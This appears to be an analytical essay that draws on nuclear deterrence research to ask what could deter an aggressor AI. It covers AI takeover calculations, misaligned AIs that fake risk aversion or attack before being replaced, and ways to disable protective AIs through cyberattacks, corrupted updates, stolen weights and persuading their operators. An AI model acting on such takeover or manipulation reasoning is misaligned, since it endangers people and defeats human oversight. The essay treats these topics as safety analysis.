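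Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied a different kind of event, the compellent threat, which demands that an opponent do something, such as hand over territory, or stop something it is already doing. Sechser had built a data set of compellent threats backed by military force. According to Preble and Ruiz, Sechser and Fuhrmann found in their 2017 book that challengers that had nuclear weapons when their opponents did not succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for challengers without any. They explain this by arguing that nuclear weapons are useless for seizing territory, and that few people believe a threat to use them over anything less than survival.

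In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) criticized an earlier version of this work because a challenger's nuclear weapons were associated with less success in 10 of the 29 relevant models in the online appendix, and conventional weakness seemed to help. He called such findings bizarre and blamed the data. One reader replied that the conventional balance was statistically significant in only one of the 69 models she had counted. Kroenig is right that it would be strange if weakness helped a state coerce others, but it would be much less strange if nuclear weapons made no difference to most demands.

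The two findings conflict less than they seem. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helps a state get what it demands, often from a country that has none, while Kroenig asked whether having more of them helps against another nuclear power. Nuclear weapons could be useless for coercing a neighbour over a border and still affect a stand-off between two nuclear powers. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argue in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that nuclear crises work in different ways, so it is unsurprising that results change with the method, cases and coding.

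*The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (David Logan, 2022) argues that warhead totals are an inadequate measure of the balance. They leave out accuracy, warning systems and how many weapons would survive an attack. Kroenig defends the totals as the best measure available for every nuclear state in every year. He also suspects that in detailed simulations of a war, the side with more warheads would nearly always turn out to be superior. That is plausible for the United States against North Korea, but much less so for India against Pakistan.

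All these studies also suffer from selection effects, because researchers see only the disputes that become public confrontations. Imagine 100 disputes in which the stronger state has a big nuclear advantage. The weaker state gives in quietly in 80 of them, and resists in the other 20 and loses eight times. In 100 similar disputes without the advantage, the opponent gives in quietly in 40, and resists in 60 and loses 24 times. The stronger state wins 40 per cent of the visible crises in both cases, so a data set would show no effect, even though the advantage raised its total successes from 64 to 88. The bias can also run the other way if strong states start crises only over issues they expect to win, because their high success rate will make nuclear superiority look more useful than it is.

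This is why Kroenig and Glaser disagree about which crises to include. Glaser would leave out the Congo in 1964, Angola in 1975 and several others, because nobody was seriously contemplating nuclear war. Kroenig replies that a state may back down early because it fears nuclear war, so keeping only the most dangerous crises would distort the sample. He has a point, but it also applies to disputes that never became crises. In his book, he tries to deal with those by looking at when every pair of states did or didn't make compellent threats. A Stimson Center commentary sides with Glaser and argues that the conclusions depend on a few key cases.

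### Four crises

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the most important of them. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Kroenig quotes General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote to McNamara during the crisis that the United States had the strategic advantage and that this was no time to run scared. The Treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, later said that American nuclear superiority had made the Russians back off.

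Preble and Ruiz give more weight to Kennedy, who had to make the decisions. He told McNamara afterwards that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been a substantial deterrent to him. During the crisis he secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, against the advice of most of his staff, and he hid the deal so well that Dillon didn't know of it. Both governments also nearly lost control of the crisis. When American ships dropped depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, its captain believed that the war had already started, so the balance of warheads didn't deter him from ordering the launch of a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, refused his consent.

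So superiority didn't make Kennedy feel safe. But Kroenig's theory is mainly about the weaker side, and the evidence on Khrushchev is more mixed. He withdrew the missiles from Cuba in return for the removal of American missiles from Turkey and a promise not to invade Cuba, and he wrote in a note at the time that he had achieved his goal. The reviewer Rachel Whitlark points out that he had put missiles in Cuba to bring American targets within range, so he clearly thought some kind of nuclear balance mattered. The United States was also much stronger in conventional forces around Cuba, which may explain his retreat just as well as its nuclear superiority does.

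In March 1969 China, which had only a rudimentary nuclear force, ambushed Soviet border guards on an island in the Ussuri River and killed 31 of them. Moscow responded with months of nuclear threats. In August a KGB officer serving as a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Chinese leaders took the danger more seriously after the CIA director disclosed that Moscow had been sounding out other governments. They agreed to talks in September, and by mid-October Mao and other senior leaders had left the capital.

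Kroenig counts this as a rare success for nuclear compellence. Preble and Ruiz object that China agreed only to talk. It conceded no territory, and the border dispute outlasted the Soviet Union. According to Higgins and colleagues, Chinese troops stayed on the island. The threats probably helped to end the fighting and bring China into talks, but this effect was modest given that conditions were nearly ideal. The Soviet Union had an enormous advantage, and China's weapons might not have survived a first strike. That advantage also hadn't stopped China from starting the conflict. Soviet officers doubted that even a nuclear attack would defeat such a large country, and they feared a long war with its army.

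Kroenig also credits American superiority with keeping Soviet troops out of the Middle East at the end of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, when the United States had nearly twice as many warheads. The United States briefly raised its nuclear alert level after the CIA reported that Soviet nuclear weapons were on their way to Egypt. Later research found that the report was wrong. Preble and Ruiz think Moscow would never have risked war for Egypt and Syria, partly because under the Brezhnev Doctrine it claimed a right to intervene only in socialist states. That reason is weak, because claiming a right to intervene in socialist states doesn't rule out intervening elsewhere. Still, the Soviet Union had ordinary reasons to avoid a clash with the United States. Kroenig adds that Washington persuaded Israel to observe the ceasefire, but having more warheads than Moscow can hardly explain American influence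 over an ally.

In 1999 Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied positions near Kargil. India, which probably had more material for bombs, drove them back but kept its own troops and aircraft on its side of the line. Pegahi notes that India had responded more boldly in 1965, before either country had nuclear weapons. India's army chief at the time of Kargil, Ved Prakash Malik, wrote that the cabinet never discussed the nuclear factor in its meetings on the war, though he assumed it was on ministers' minds. Kroenig cites two other Indian officials who thought the nuclear balance mattered. His theory allows for some caution by the stronger side, so India's restraint doesn't refute it. But neither government reliably knew which had the better arsenal, so Kargil can't be a good test of superiority. It seems a better example of nuclear weapons making both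 sides careful.

### The case with two opponents

Kroenig answers the historians by asking why governments kept paying for superiority if it did nothing for them. In Goldgeier and colleagues' roundtable, he points out that Nixon and Kissinger worried about losing it when the Soviet Union already had more than ten thousand warheads. In 1979, when the Soviet total was above twenty thousand, Harold Brown told Congress that he still wanted to be able to hit Soviet nuclear forces to limit the damage in a war. These officials had the best information available, and they acted as though extra weapons had some use.

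But officials can have other reasons for buying weapons. Alexandre Debs, whose explanation Preble and Ruiz adopt, argues that when nobody can tell which nuclear policy works, leaders are safest if they follow the accepted standard. Leaders looked competent when they pursued superiority and would have looked reckless if they had abandoned it. If Debs is right, the size of the American arsenal is poor evidence that superiority helped.

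Kroenig's case for superiority is stronger on extended deterrence. The United States has promised to defend more than thirty allies, and it is much harder to believe that a president would risk American cities for Estonia than for Alaska. Reducing the damage an enemy could do makes the promise easier to believe. Preble and Ruiz largely don't address this argument, because they limit their paper to deterring attacks on a country's own territory. It is the part of the case for superiority most relevant to protective AIs, since they would also be defending others.

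The newest argument is about the number of opponents. In 2023 the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan group of 12 that included Kroenig, considered what would happen if the country faced Russia and China as nuclear peers at the same time. It concluded that the United States needs a force that is "either larger in size, different in composition, or both". Preble and Ruiz complain that the Commission was vague about how large a force would be enough.

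Even a government that wants only to retaliate may need a larger force if it has two opponents. In the earlier calculation, a force of 278 warheads could deliver 50 after a first strike. To deliver 50 to each of two countries after a joint attack, it would need 556 warheads, assuming two attackers destroy no larger a share of the force than one would. If the joint attack halved the share that survived, it would need 1,111. A submarine force that neither attacker could find would need a number closer to the lower figure. The present American stockpile is more than three times the higher figure.

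Superiority over both Russia and China would require much more. The United States would need another 1,200 warheads just to match the roughly 4,900 that the two countries hold between them, even if neither responded by building more. To limit damage, it would also have to destroy silos, submarines and mobile launchers in both countries at once. The two-peer problem is therefore a good reason to check whether the present force can survive a joint attack, but a weaker reason to seek superiority, which becomes harder to reach with each additional strong opponent.

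### Deterring attacks and winning concessions

In all four crises, the side with more weapons at best roughly restored the previous situation. The missiles left Cuba, the shooting stopped on the Ussuri, Soviet troops stayed out of Egypt and Pakistani troops left Kargil. None of the stronger powers used its advantage to win territory or a lasting political concession. This pattern fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that nuclear threats are poor tools for changing the status quo. It fits only a modest form of Kroenig's theory, in which superiority may help a state reverse a rival's recent move.

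The evidence about deterring attacks is somewhat more encouraging. China and Pakistan both challenged better-armed nuclear powers, but only with limited forces near their borders. No nuclear power has tried to conquer or destroy another. Luck, or governments being satisfied with the status quo, may explain this as much as nuclear weapons do. Countries with small arsenals have also avoided such attacks, so the record doesn't show that superiority is necessary.

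All of these opponents were governments run by people who expected a nuclear war to ruin them, and brinkmanship depends on that shared fear. Kroenig's data cover who backs down when both sides want to avoid a fight, so even if he is entirely right about states, his data can't show how much compute protective AIs would need. An aggressor AI might not fear a fight, and might attack because it expected to win.

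## What cost would an aggressor AI find unacceptable?

Nuclear threats frighten governments largely because a government can rebuild a destroyed city but can't bring back its inhabitants. Brodie could therefore treat C, the cost of retaliation in the deterrence condition, as enormous without saying much about what the aggressor wanted. We can't do the same for an AI, which may have no population to protect and can keep copies of itself in several countries. It might regard the loss of most of its data centres as only an expensive setback.

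The size of C depends on what the AI values, and on how much of that its opponents could take away for good.

### What can an AI lose?

| What the protectors could threaten | What backups and dispersal do | What is left of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the AI | One surviving copy can replace all the others | Very little, unless the protectors find every copy |
| Hardware | Dispersal saves some of it, but backups save none | The cost and delay of making new chips |
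| Energy supply | Many small sites with their own generators are harder to cut off than a few large ones | An interruption, which may be long if parts are scarce |
| Time | Neither restores it | Depends on how patient the AI is |
| Trade | Neither replaces a lost partner | Whatever the partner's goods were worth |
| The chance of achieving its goals | Both help, if restored copies keep the same goals and face no serious rival | Possibly everything |

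Running copies are the least promising target, because a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are a file that can be backed up. If the protectors delete a million running copies, the AI loses only what those copies had learned since the last backup. Chips are much harder to replace because making them takes specialised factories, and a stored copy can't run without chips.

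The protectors could also try to change the stored copies' goals. An AI that cared about making paperclips would then rebuild to make something else, which is worse for it than losing most of its hardware. But it could check its backups for tampering, and a single clean copy would defeat the threat. The plan is therefore about as difficult as finding and deleting every copy.

### Rebuilding from one per cent

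A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay about whether advanced AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, objected in the comments that the threat of retaliation may not deter an AI much. An AI can disperse its infrastructure and restore lost copies after the war, so it might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy were completely destroyed. The remaining 1 per cent could rebuild and then expand without opposition.

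An aggressor AI that lost 99 per cent of what it has would need to double the remainder about 6.6 times to recover (2^6.6 is roughly 100). If nothing else goes wrong, the loss sets it back by the time those doublings take. At 3 per cent growth a year, roughly the recent rate for the world economy, that would be more than 150 years. With automated factories that doubled every year, it would be less than seven.

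The delay matters more if the AI discounts the future steeply. The table shows the share of a victory's value that the AI loses by having to rebuild first.

| Time to double | Delay | Loss at a 1% yearly discount rate | Loss at a 10% yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 months | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 6% | 47% |
| 5 years | 33 years | 28% | 96% |

In the first section's example, victory was worth 100, peace 30 and failure nothing, and the attack had an even chance of success. Suppose retaliation is certain and destroys 99 per cent of the aggressor's resources, and what remains then doubles every year. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, victory is still worth 94, so attacking is worth 47, more than peace, and the AI attacks. At 10 per cent, victory is worth only 53, so attacking is worth 26.5 and the AI keeps the peace. A patient AI that can rebuild quickly is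 the hardest to deter with such retaliation.

The calculation assumes that whatever survives can start growing immediately. But a random 1 per cent of an industrial economy might include plenty of warehouses and no advanced chip factory, and the aggressor would have to replace whatever was missing before the economy could double for the first time. Protectors with limited ability to retaliate should therefore target whatever takes longest to replace. This would work less well if the aggressor had stored spare equipment or built small, self-sufficient sites.

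The reader's objection also holds only if the aggressor completely destroys its enemy. Suppose the aggressor began with 100 units of resources and has 1 left, while a hidden protective AI has 3. If both grow at the same rate, the protector stays three times as large and can attack or obstruct the aggressor as it rebuilds. The aggressor has lost most of its chance of winning everything, which is far worse than a delay of 6.6 doublings.

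The prospect of a surviving rival could deter the patient AI from the example, for which victory followed by unopposed rebuilding is worth 94. Suppose that if a rival survives, the aggressor has only an even chance of prevailing in the end, so victory is worth 47. If the chance that a rival survives is 80 per cent, the average value of victory falls to 56.4 and the value of attacking to 28.2, just below the 30 the AI gets from peace.

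Deterrence here depends on both the retaliation and the reserve. A protector with 3 units poses little threat to an aggressor that still has 100, but a serious threat to one that retaliation has reduced to 1. An unaligned AI that stayed out of the war and has 10 units could also threaten the weakened aggressor, though the outcome might be bad for humanity. A costly victory is therefore more dangerous for an aggressor surrounded by several independent AIs than for one facing a single opponent.

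The essay's reply to the reader accepted that some agents are much easier to threaten than others. An agent that cares mainly about the future, recovers easily and tolerates risk will attack with a fairly small advantage. An agent that values things that already exist, as a democracy values its civilians, will attack only if it is nearly sure of winning with few losses. The reply applied this to governments too, and raised the worry that leaders who no longer needed their civilians for production might care less about protecting them. By the same reasoning, an AI with a goal about one particular forest or company would be easier to deter than one that wanted as many paperclips as possible, since no backup could restore the forest.

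### Why the shape of the preferences matters

An AI's attitude to risk can determine whether it attacks, even if nobody would retaliate. Suppose it has 1 per cent of the world's resources in peace and a 5 per cent chance of winning everything if it attacks. If the attack fails, it is left with nothing. An AI that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, would attack, because attacking is worth 0.05 to it and peace only 0.01.

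Now suppose an AI values resources by their square root. The attack is still worth 0.05, because the square root of 1 is 1, but peace is worth 0.10. This AI keeps the peace, although it is as strong as the other AI and has the same offer.

| Share of resources in peace | Highest chance of victory at which a linear AI keeps the peace | The same for a square-root AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
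| 4% | 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% |

Protectors that rely on denial alone must hold a linear AI with a 1 per cent share to a 1 in 100 chance of victory, which probably requires near-superiority. If they face a square-root AI with a 25 per cent share instead, they need only an even chance of winning. Few other changes in the deterrence condition reduce the strength protectors need by so much.

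A paperclip maximiser would naturally have linear preferences, because twice as much steel makes twice as many paperclips, so it has no obvious reason to be content with a small share. But an AI that wanted to run one excellent observatory would gain little from a second galaxy. An AI that wants to make sure no other AI ever exists is harder to deter than either. A share of the world is worth almost nothing to it, so better terms barely raise Q.

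Diminishing returns also weaken some punishments. If retaliation permanently destroys half of what a victorious AI has won, a linear AI loses 50 per cent of the value, but a square-root AI loses only 29 per cent. A permanent loss that left the winner with less than it had in peace would deter either, but one is hard to inflict because the winner can rebuild.

### Making peace attractive to a misaligned AI

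In *Risk-Averse AIs*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) suggest that developers try to create such preferences deliberately. They consider a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend. If it openly pursued those goals, its developers would modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill propose giving it something to lose by paying it and letting it spend the money as it likes, subject to safety checks.

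People could not realistically offer a linear AI enough to keep it from attempting a takeover. If it had a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, they would have to offer it more than half the universe. It could use that share to seize the rest, and it might not believe the offer.

They therefore recommend training AIs to have diminishing returns to resources, such as money and compute, whatever their final goals turn out to be. Their target is constant absolute risk aversion, which means that an agent makes the same choices between gambles however rich it already is. Its value for wealth w is

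**u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)**

where a larger α means more caution. The value never rises above 1, even if w is the whole universe. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the AI prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100.

Suppose this AI has a 50 per cent chance of a successful rebellion, and puts only a 51 per cent chance on humans paying it a promised sum x if it cooperates. Victory is worth almost exactly 1, so it cooperates if

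**0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50**

This holds once x is above about $393, which Thornley and MacAskill round up to $394. If the AI discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. They recommend paying far more for safety, and paying every running copy, since copies may not care about each other's income. Even if α were ten thousand times smaller, the necessary sum would be about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day.

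An AI can also be too cautious. If α were much higher, it might choose a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 over a 51 per cent chance of getting $394.

The threat of retaliation after a victory would do little to deter such an AI, because even if the protectors destroyed 99 per cent of its winnings, it would still have far more than it needed to bring u(w) close to 1. Deterrence would depend on Q, the value of peace, and on p, the chance that the attack succeeds. The protectors would mainly need to keep p below the AI's confidence that people would pay it. If it were 90 per cent confident of payment, a large enough wage would deter it from an attack with an 85 per cent chance of success, but no wage would deter it from one with a 95 per cent chance.

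Thornley and MacAskill accept that limit. They see the payments as a safeguard against AIs that are powerful but unsure of winning. If offered payment, such AIs might reveal their misalignment or help with safety research on stronger systems. Risk aversion is therefore a poor substitute for protection against an aggressor that expects to win easily.

### How developers might train it

Some of the suggested training methods are fairly ordinary. Developers could describe the AI as risk-averse in the document that sets out its intended character, or train it on texts about risk-averse AIs or on answers to hypothetical gambles. They could also adjust the model's internal activity while it runs.

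Two further proposals involve real payments. In the first, developers offer the AI lotteries for money or compute and train it to choose with the right amount of caution. They then run the lottery it chose and let it spend the winnings. In the second, they add payments to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. They set each payment so that maximising the expected score is the same as maximising the expected value of u(w).

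Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is easier to train than full obedience, because a formula can check whether the AI chose the right gamble and because many degrees of caution would do. But no developer can safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world during training. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, and admit that a takeover would still be a vastly larger prize. An AI that already wanted to take over could also fake caution until it had a good opportunity.

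Strong risk aversion might also create dangers. An AI that wanted only human welfare, and was extremely averse to bad outcomes, might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny chance of disaster. It might even try to end humanity to rule out a worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining their proposal with the goal of maximising welfare, and prefer AIs that follow instructions within fixed limits.

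They are less worried that a clever AI would reason its way out of its caution. Some risk-averse agents would accept a long series of gambles that they would refuse one at a time, because the risks partly average out. But an agent with constant absolute risk aversion that dislikes each of a set of independent gambles also dislikes the whole set. This removes one reason for an AI to change its preferences, but it doesn't show that training would produce those preferences.

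### Tests on existing models

Thornley and MacAskill report that, in early experiments by Kristina Zhang, Thornley and others, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high ones. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, including Thornley, tried the method of describing the AI's character. They used two Qwen and two Gemma open models with between 9 and 31 billion parameters. For each model, they wrote first-person descriptions that included statements such as "I am risk-averse" and a formula for the target. One copy of the model had the description in its prompt, and the researchers trained another copy to behave the same way without it.

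Each test question offered a choice between gambles, with one option suited to an agent with α = 0.01 and others suited to a risk-neutral or overly cautious agent. All four models behaved as intended when given the description. After training, the Gemma models no longer needed the description to nearly match their teachers, but the Qwen models improved much less.

The results changed when the questions took a different format, such as a choice within a longer task or the word "likely" instead of a percentage. On these questions, the best Qwen versions chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on the original kind of question. For Gemma, direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question testing whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

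These results are encouraging for a training method, but they are weak evidence about how an aggressor would behave, because the models were small, the payoffs were hypothetical, and no model had a real opportunity to seize power.

Without such training, models may be becoming less risk-averse. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and measured the guaranteed amount each would accept instead. For OpenAI's full-size models, that amount rose from about 7.6 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.5 with GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. They think newer models increasingly just calculate the expected value. Claude Opus 5 was an exception that chose more cautiously and less consistently, and its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose.

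Higher stakes made the leading models more cautious. In the largest test, the gamble paid $5 million or $15 million with equal probability.

| Model or type of agent | Certain sum it would accept instead |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral agent | $10 million |
| Square-root agent | $9.3 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $9.2 million |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | about $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about $7.6 million |
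| Thornley and MacAskill's target, with α at 0.01 | just over $5 million |

The sums for the three types of agent follow from their formulas. At these stakes, the four models were about as cautious as the square-root agent, or more cautious. If they treated power the same way, they would turn down the 5 per cent chance of winning everything. But they are far less cautious than they would need to be for 10 cents a day to be enough.

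There are several reasons not to rely on this. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, but an aggressor might face a small chance of an enormous gain. The models may have been imitating how people answer questions about money. When the researchers told some models that their tokens would determine how many extra processor cores they received, Opus 5 became more cautious, but GPT-5.6 didn't change its choices. A test with dollars may therefore not predict how a model would gamble with compute.

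### What if the AI needs something from people?

An aggressor could also be unwilling to destroy a useful trading partner. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that this could restrain even an extremely strong AI that places no value on human welfare. In his example, the AI wants zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, humans can punish it or do nothing.

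The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. Humans punish theft only if that leaves them better off than accepting it. The AI can predict their choice, so it buys the zinc if they would punish theft and steals it otherwise. Punishment in this game also recovers the stolen zinc, which gives humans a practical reason to carry it out. Nuclear retaliation is a harder threat to believe because it wouldn't recover what was lost.

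Thompson then makes the AI too strong for humans to punish, but gives it rivals of similar strength. If it steals everything, people move some of their production to a rival's territory. It may do better by skimming, which means taking a limited amount in each period so that people stay. Let S be the gain from taking everything once, T the income from skimming, and s the smaller income left after people have moved. If the AI values a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain now, it skims if

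**δ(S − s) ≥ S − T**

The left side is what the AI loses later by stealing, and the right side is what it gains immediately. With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, δ must be at least two-thirds.

In the next version, people cannot flee. A dominant AI may still choose not to take everything from them, because people left with nothing will produce less. The economist Mancur Olson similarly argued that a dictator who expects to keep taking a share of the country's output has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity. The inequality is the same, with T now standing for a tax. Thompson thinks a digital AI with no natural lifespan would be patient enough to tax people rather than ruin them. The people would survive, perhaps as slaves, so this is a low standard of safety.

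In his last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough for themselves, which leaves little worth stealing. To get more zinc, the AI has to pay before they make it. It does so if its patience, δ, is at least I/E, where E is the value of trade to the AI and I is the value of ignoring people. With E = 50 and I = 30, the threshold is 0.6.

This arrangement is fragile. Thompson's model doesn't let the AI collect the zinc and then take back its payment, which an AI that strong could presumably do. The AI might also force people to work. The model does show why stealing existing goods is a poor way to get future ones, but only if people control how much they produce.

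### Would people still produce anything the AI wants?

Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the idea that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. An AI that could design spacecraft would give up valuable work if it made its own zinc, so it might leave zinc production to humans.

That explains why the AI might trade with people who already own their land, but not why it would let them keep it. Suppose a piece of land supports workers who can pay the AI 40 units a year in tax, while machines on the same land would produce 60. Taking the land here raises the AI's later income, so s is 60 and T is 40. With S still at 100, the inequality becomes 40δ ≥ 60, which no δ below 1 can satisfy. More patience makes seizure more attractive, because the AI would enjoy the extra output for longer. Similarly, once tractors were cheap enough, working horses could still pull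 a plough, but farmers had better uses for the land that grew their feed.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people have. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to limit pollution or other accidental harm. But people can't pay an AI that wants nothing they can offer, and an AI that wants their land or energy does have a reason to steal.

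Human output could therefore protect people while AIs still depend on human-run factories, power stations or repair work. How long that lasts depends partly on how quickly people hand these over to machines. Protective AIs might extend the protection by making things the aggressor finds hard to produce, especially if their knowledge or equipment wouldn't survive an attack. This would raise Q even after human labour had lost its value to the aggressor.

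### AIs with little time left

The promise of future trade means little to an AI that expects its developers to replace it next month. Suppose peace is worth 3 a year to the AI, ignoring discounting. If it expects ten years of peace, Q is 30, as in the first section's example, and the expected cost of retaliation must be above 20 to deter it. If it expects to be replaced after one year, Q falls to 3 and the expected cost must be above 47, which puts the AI in much the same position as Japan's leaders in 1941.

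Similarly, in Thompson's model, an otherwise perfectly patient AI with a 40 per cent chance of being replaced in each period behaves as if δ were 0.6. In the earlier example, δ needed to be at least two-thirds, so this AI would steal.

An AI can also have a short horizon because it doesn't care about the distant future. Thompson warns that training AIs to be short-sighted could backfire, since they would take what they could immediately. Other researchers, including Carlsmith and Thornley, have suggested that such AIs would be less inclined to seek power. Both could be right, depending on how soon the AI would benefit from an attack. An AI that cares only about this week has little reason to attempt a conquest that takes a year, but it may steal from an unguarded account today. An AI that cares about the next thousand years but expects to be deleted on Friday is more dangerous, because it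 still wants the long-term gains and has almost nothing to lose by trying for them.

In their risk-aversion experiments, Dhoot and colleagues found that the training also made all four models more likely to say they preferred immediate rewards. If that reflected a real loss of patience, the training could make an AI more willing to accept a small payment today but less interested in keeping a long-term agreement.

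Developers could make replacement less threatening by keeping the old model's weights, or by promising that its earnings would keep supporting its harmless goals after it stopped running. Thornley and MacAskill suggest ways to make payments credible, including a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. An AI that believed in such an arrangement would still have something to lose by attacking on its last day in service, provided the trust could safely support its goals.

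## Could a smaller force survive a first strike by a stronger AI?

The penalty C, however large, deters an aggressor only if someone can still impose it after the attack. Britain relies on a few hidden submarines for this. A small force of protective AIs might also be enough if something could hide them from a stronger AI as the sea hides a submarine.

### A submarine and a data centre

Unlike a missile submarine, which carries nearly everything it needs, a protective AI depends on data centres, chips, electricity, networks, the model's weights and the people who run them. An attacker can target any of these.

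| | Missile submarine | Protective AI in a large data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Moves about, hidden by the sea | Fixed, and visible from space |
| Power | Its own reactor | The grid, or a generating plant that is just as visible |
| Contact with the outside | Rare, mostly to receive orders | Constant |
| Maintenance | In port, between patrols | Frequent new software and spare parts |
| People | A crew cut off from most outside influence | Operators whom an attacker can try to reach |
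| Means of retaliation | On board | Mostly elsewhere, at the other end of a network |

An attacker would have no trouble finding the largest data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks them using satellite images and building permits. At the end of November 2026 it covered 99 sites, with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment between them. The table lists the five largest. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.)

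| Site | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The five largest sites have 28 per cent of the tracked power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the 86 sites it covered in September held about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, so the five largest probably hold around an eighth. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80 per cent of the time. The institute also finds sites below 100 megawatts hard to spot. Destroying most of the world's AI compute would therefore probably take more than a hundred strikes, many of them on buildings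 that nobody has listed.

Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI calculates from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Each company presumably runs its sites with much the same software and procedures, so an intruder who got into one company might disable dozens of sites. Protective AIs spread across many sites could therefore still be very exposed to a cyberattack.

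### How an aggressor could disable a protector

Data centres have already become targets in ordinary wars. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) reported that the drone in Bahrain had only landed nearby. In October Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex. These sites housed three supercomputers with American chips that Russia can't easily replace, Connor Martin notes in *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* for the Council on Foreign Relations. An attacker may not need to reach the chips, because damage to power or cooling can disable a site whose servers are intact, as Mint's *Decoded* points out.

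In September AWS said it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged sites, although most customers had recovered using copies elsewhere. Backups could save a protective AI's weights in the same way, but not the machines that run them.

A victim with enough time can replace the computers it loses. In simulations of strikes on American and Chinese AI development in 2026, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than about three years, even when the attacker destroyed 90 per cent of existing compute. Chip factories add more compute each year than the year before, and a government can give most of the surviving chips to its leading developer. Suppose that developer used 30 of the country's 100 units of compute, and an attack leaves 10. If the developer gets nine of those, it keeps 30 per cent of its compute. Destroying the chip factories as well prolongs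 the delay, especially if the attack comes early. But an attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, many of them on the territory of a nuclear power.

This result is discouraging for states that hope to stop a rival's AI programme with missiles, but it is less reassuring for protective AIs. The simulations assume that the victim's government survives, pays for new data centres and continues its programme. An aggressor AI that disabled every protector for a month might use that time to prevent them from ever being restored. Also, if the protectors retaliated only against the aggressor's compute, they might delay it by just a few years, which would do little to deter a patient AI.

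Cyberattacks would probably suit an aggressor AI better than drones, since it would need no army and could take over the data centres undamaged. It could shut a protector down, or corrupt the protector's weights or an update so that the protector fails only when the main attack begins. Sabotaging a submarine in port doesn't affect those already at sea, but if a protective AI receives the same update everywhere, a corrupted update could reach every copy. Its operators could keep some sites a version behind, but those sites would have older defences.

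An attacker would also gain an advantage by stealing the protector's weights. It could run the protector on its own hardware and test it for weaknesses as often as it liked, whereas a navy can't rehearse against an exact duplicate of an enemy's submarine and crew. Any attack that worked in these tests would probably work on every copy of the protector.

The operators are a further weak point. People will want to be able to switch off a protective AI in case it turns out to be disloyal, so an aggressor could try to convince the operators that it has malfunctioned or is planning an attack of its own. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* tentatively expects superhuman persuasion to work very well on people without help, but much less well on people with AI advisers, because the advisers would be trusted and would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. That advantage shrinks when the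 adviser is itself under suspicion. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on national competition over AI, describes a slower method, in which a hostile state stirs up existing local resentment of data centres and of the electricity and water projects they need. The paper treats this as one threat alongside physical, cyber and supply-chain attacks.

An aggressor could also leave the protector running and cut it off from its means of retaliation. A protector that planned to shut down the aggressor's electricity would need a working connection to the grid's controls, or to people who would follow its instructions. Martin reports that in October Iran's security chief threatened undersea cables as well as data centres if the fighting resumed.

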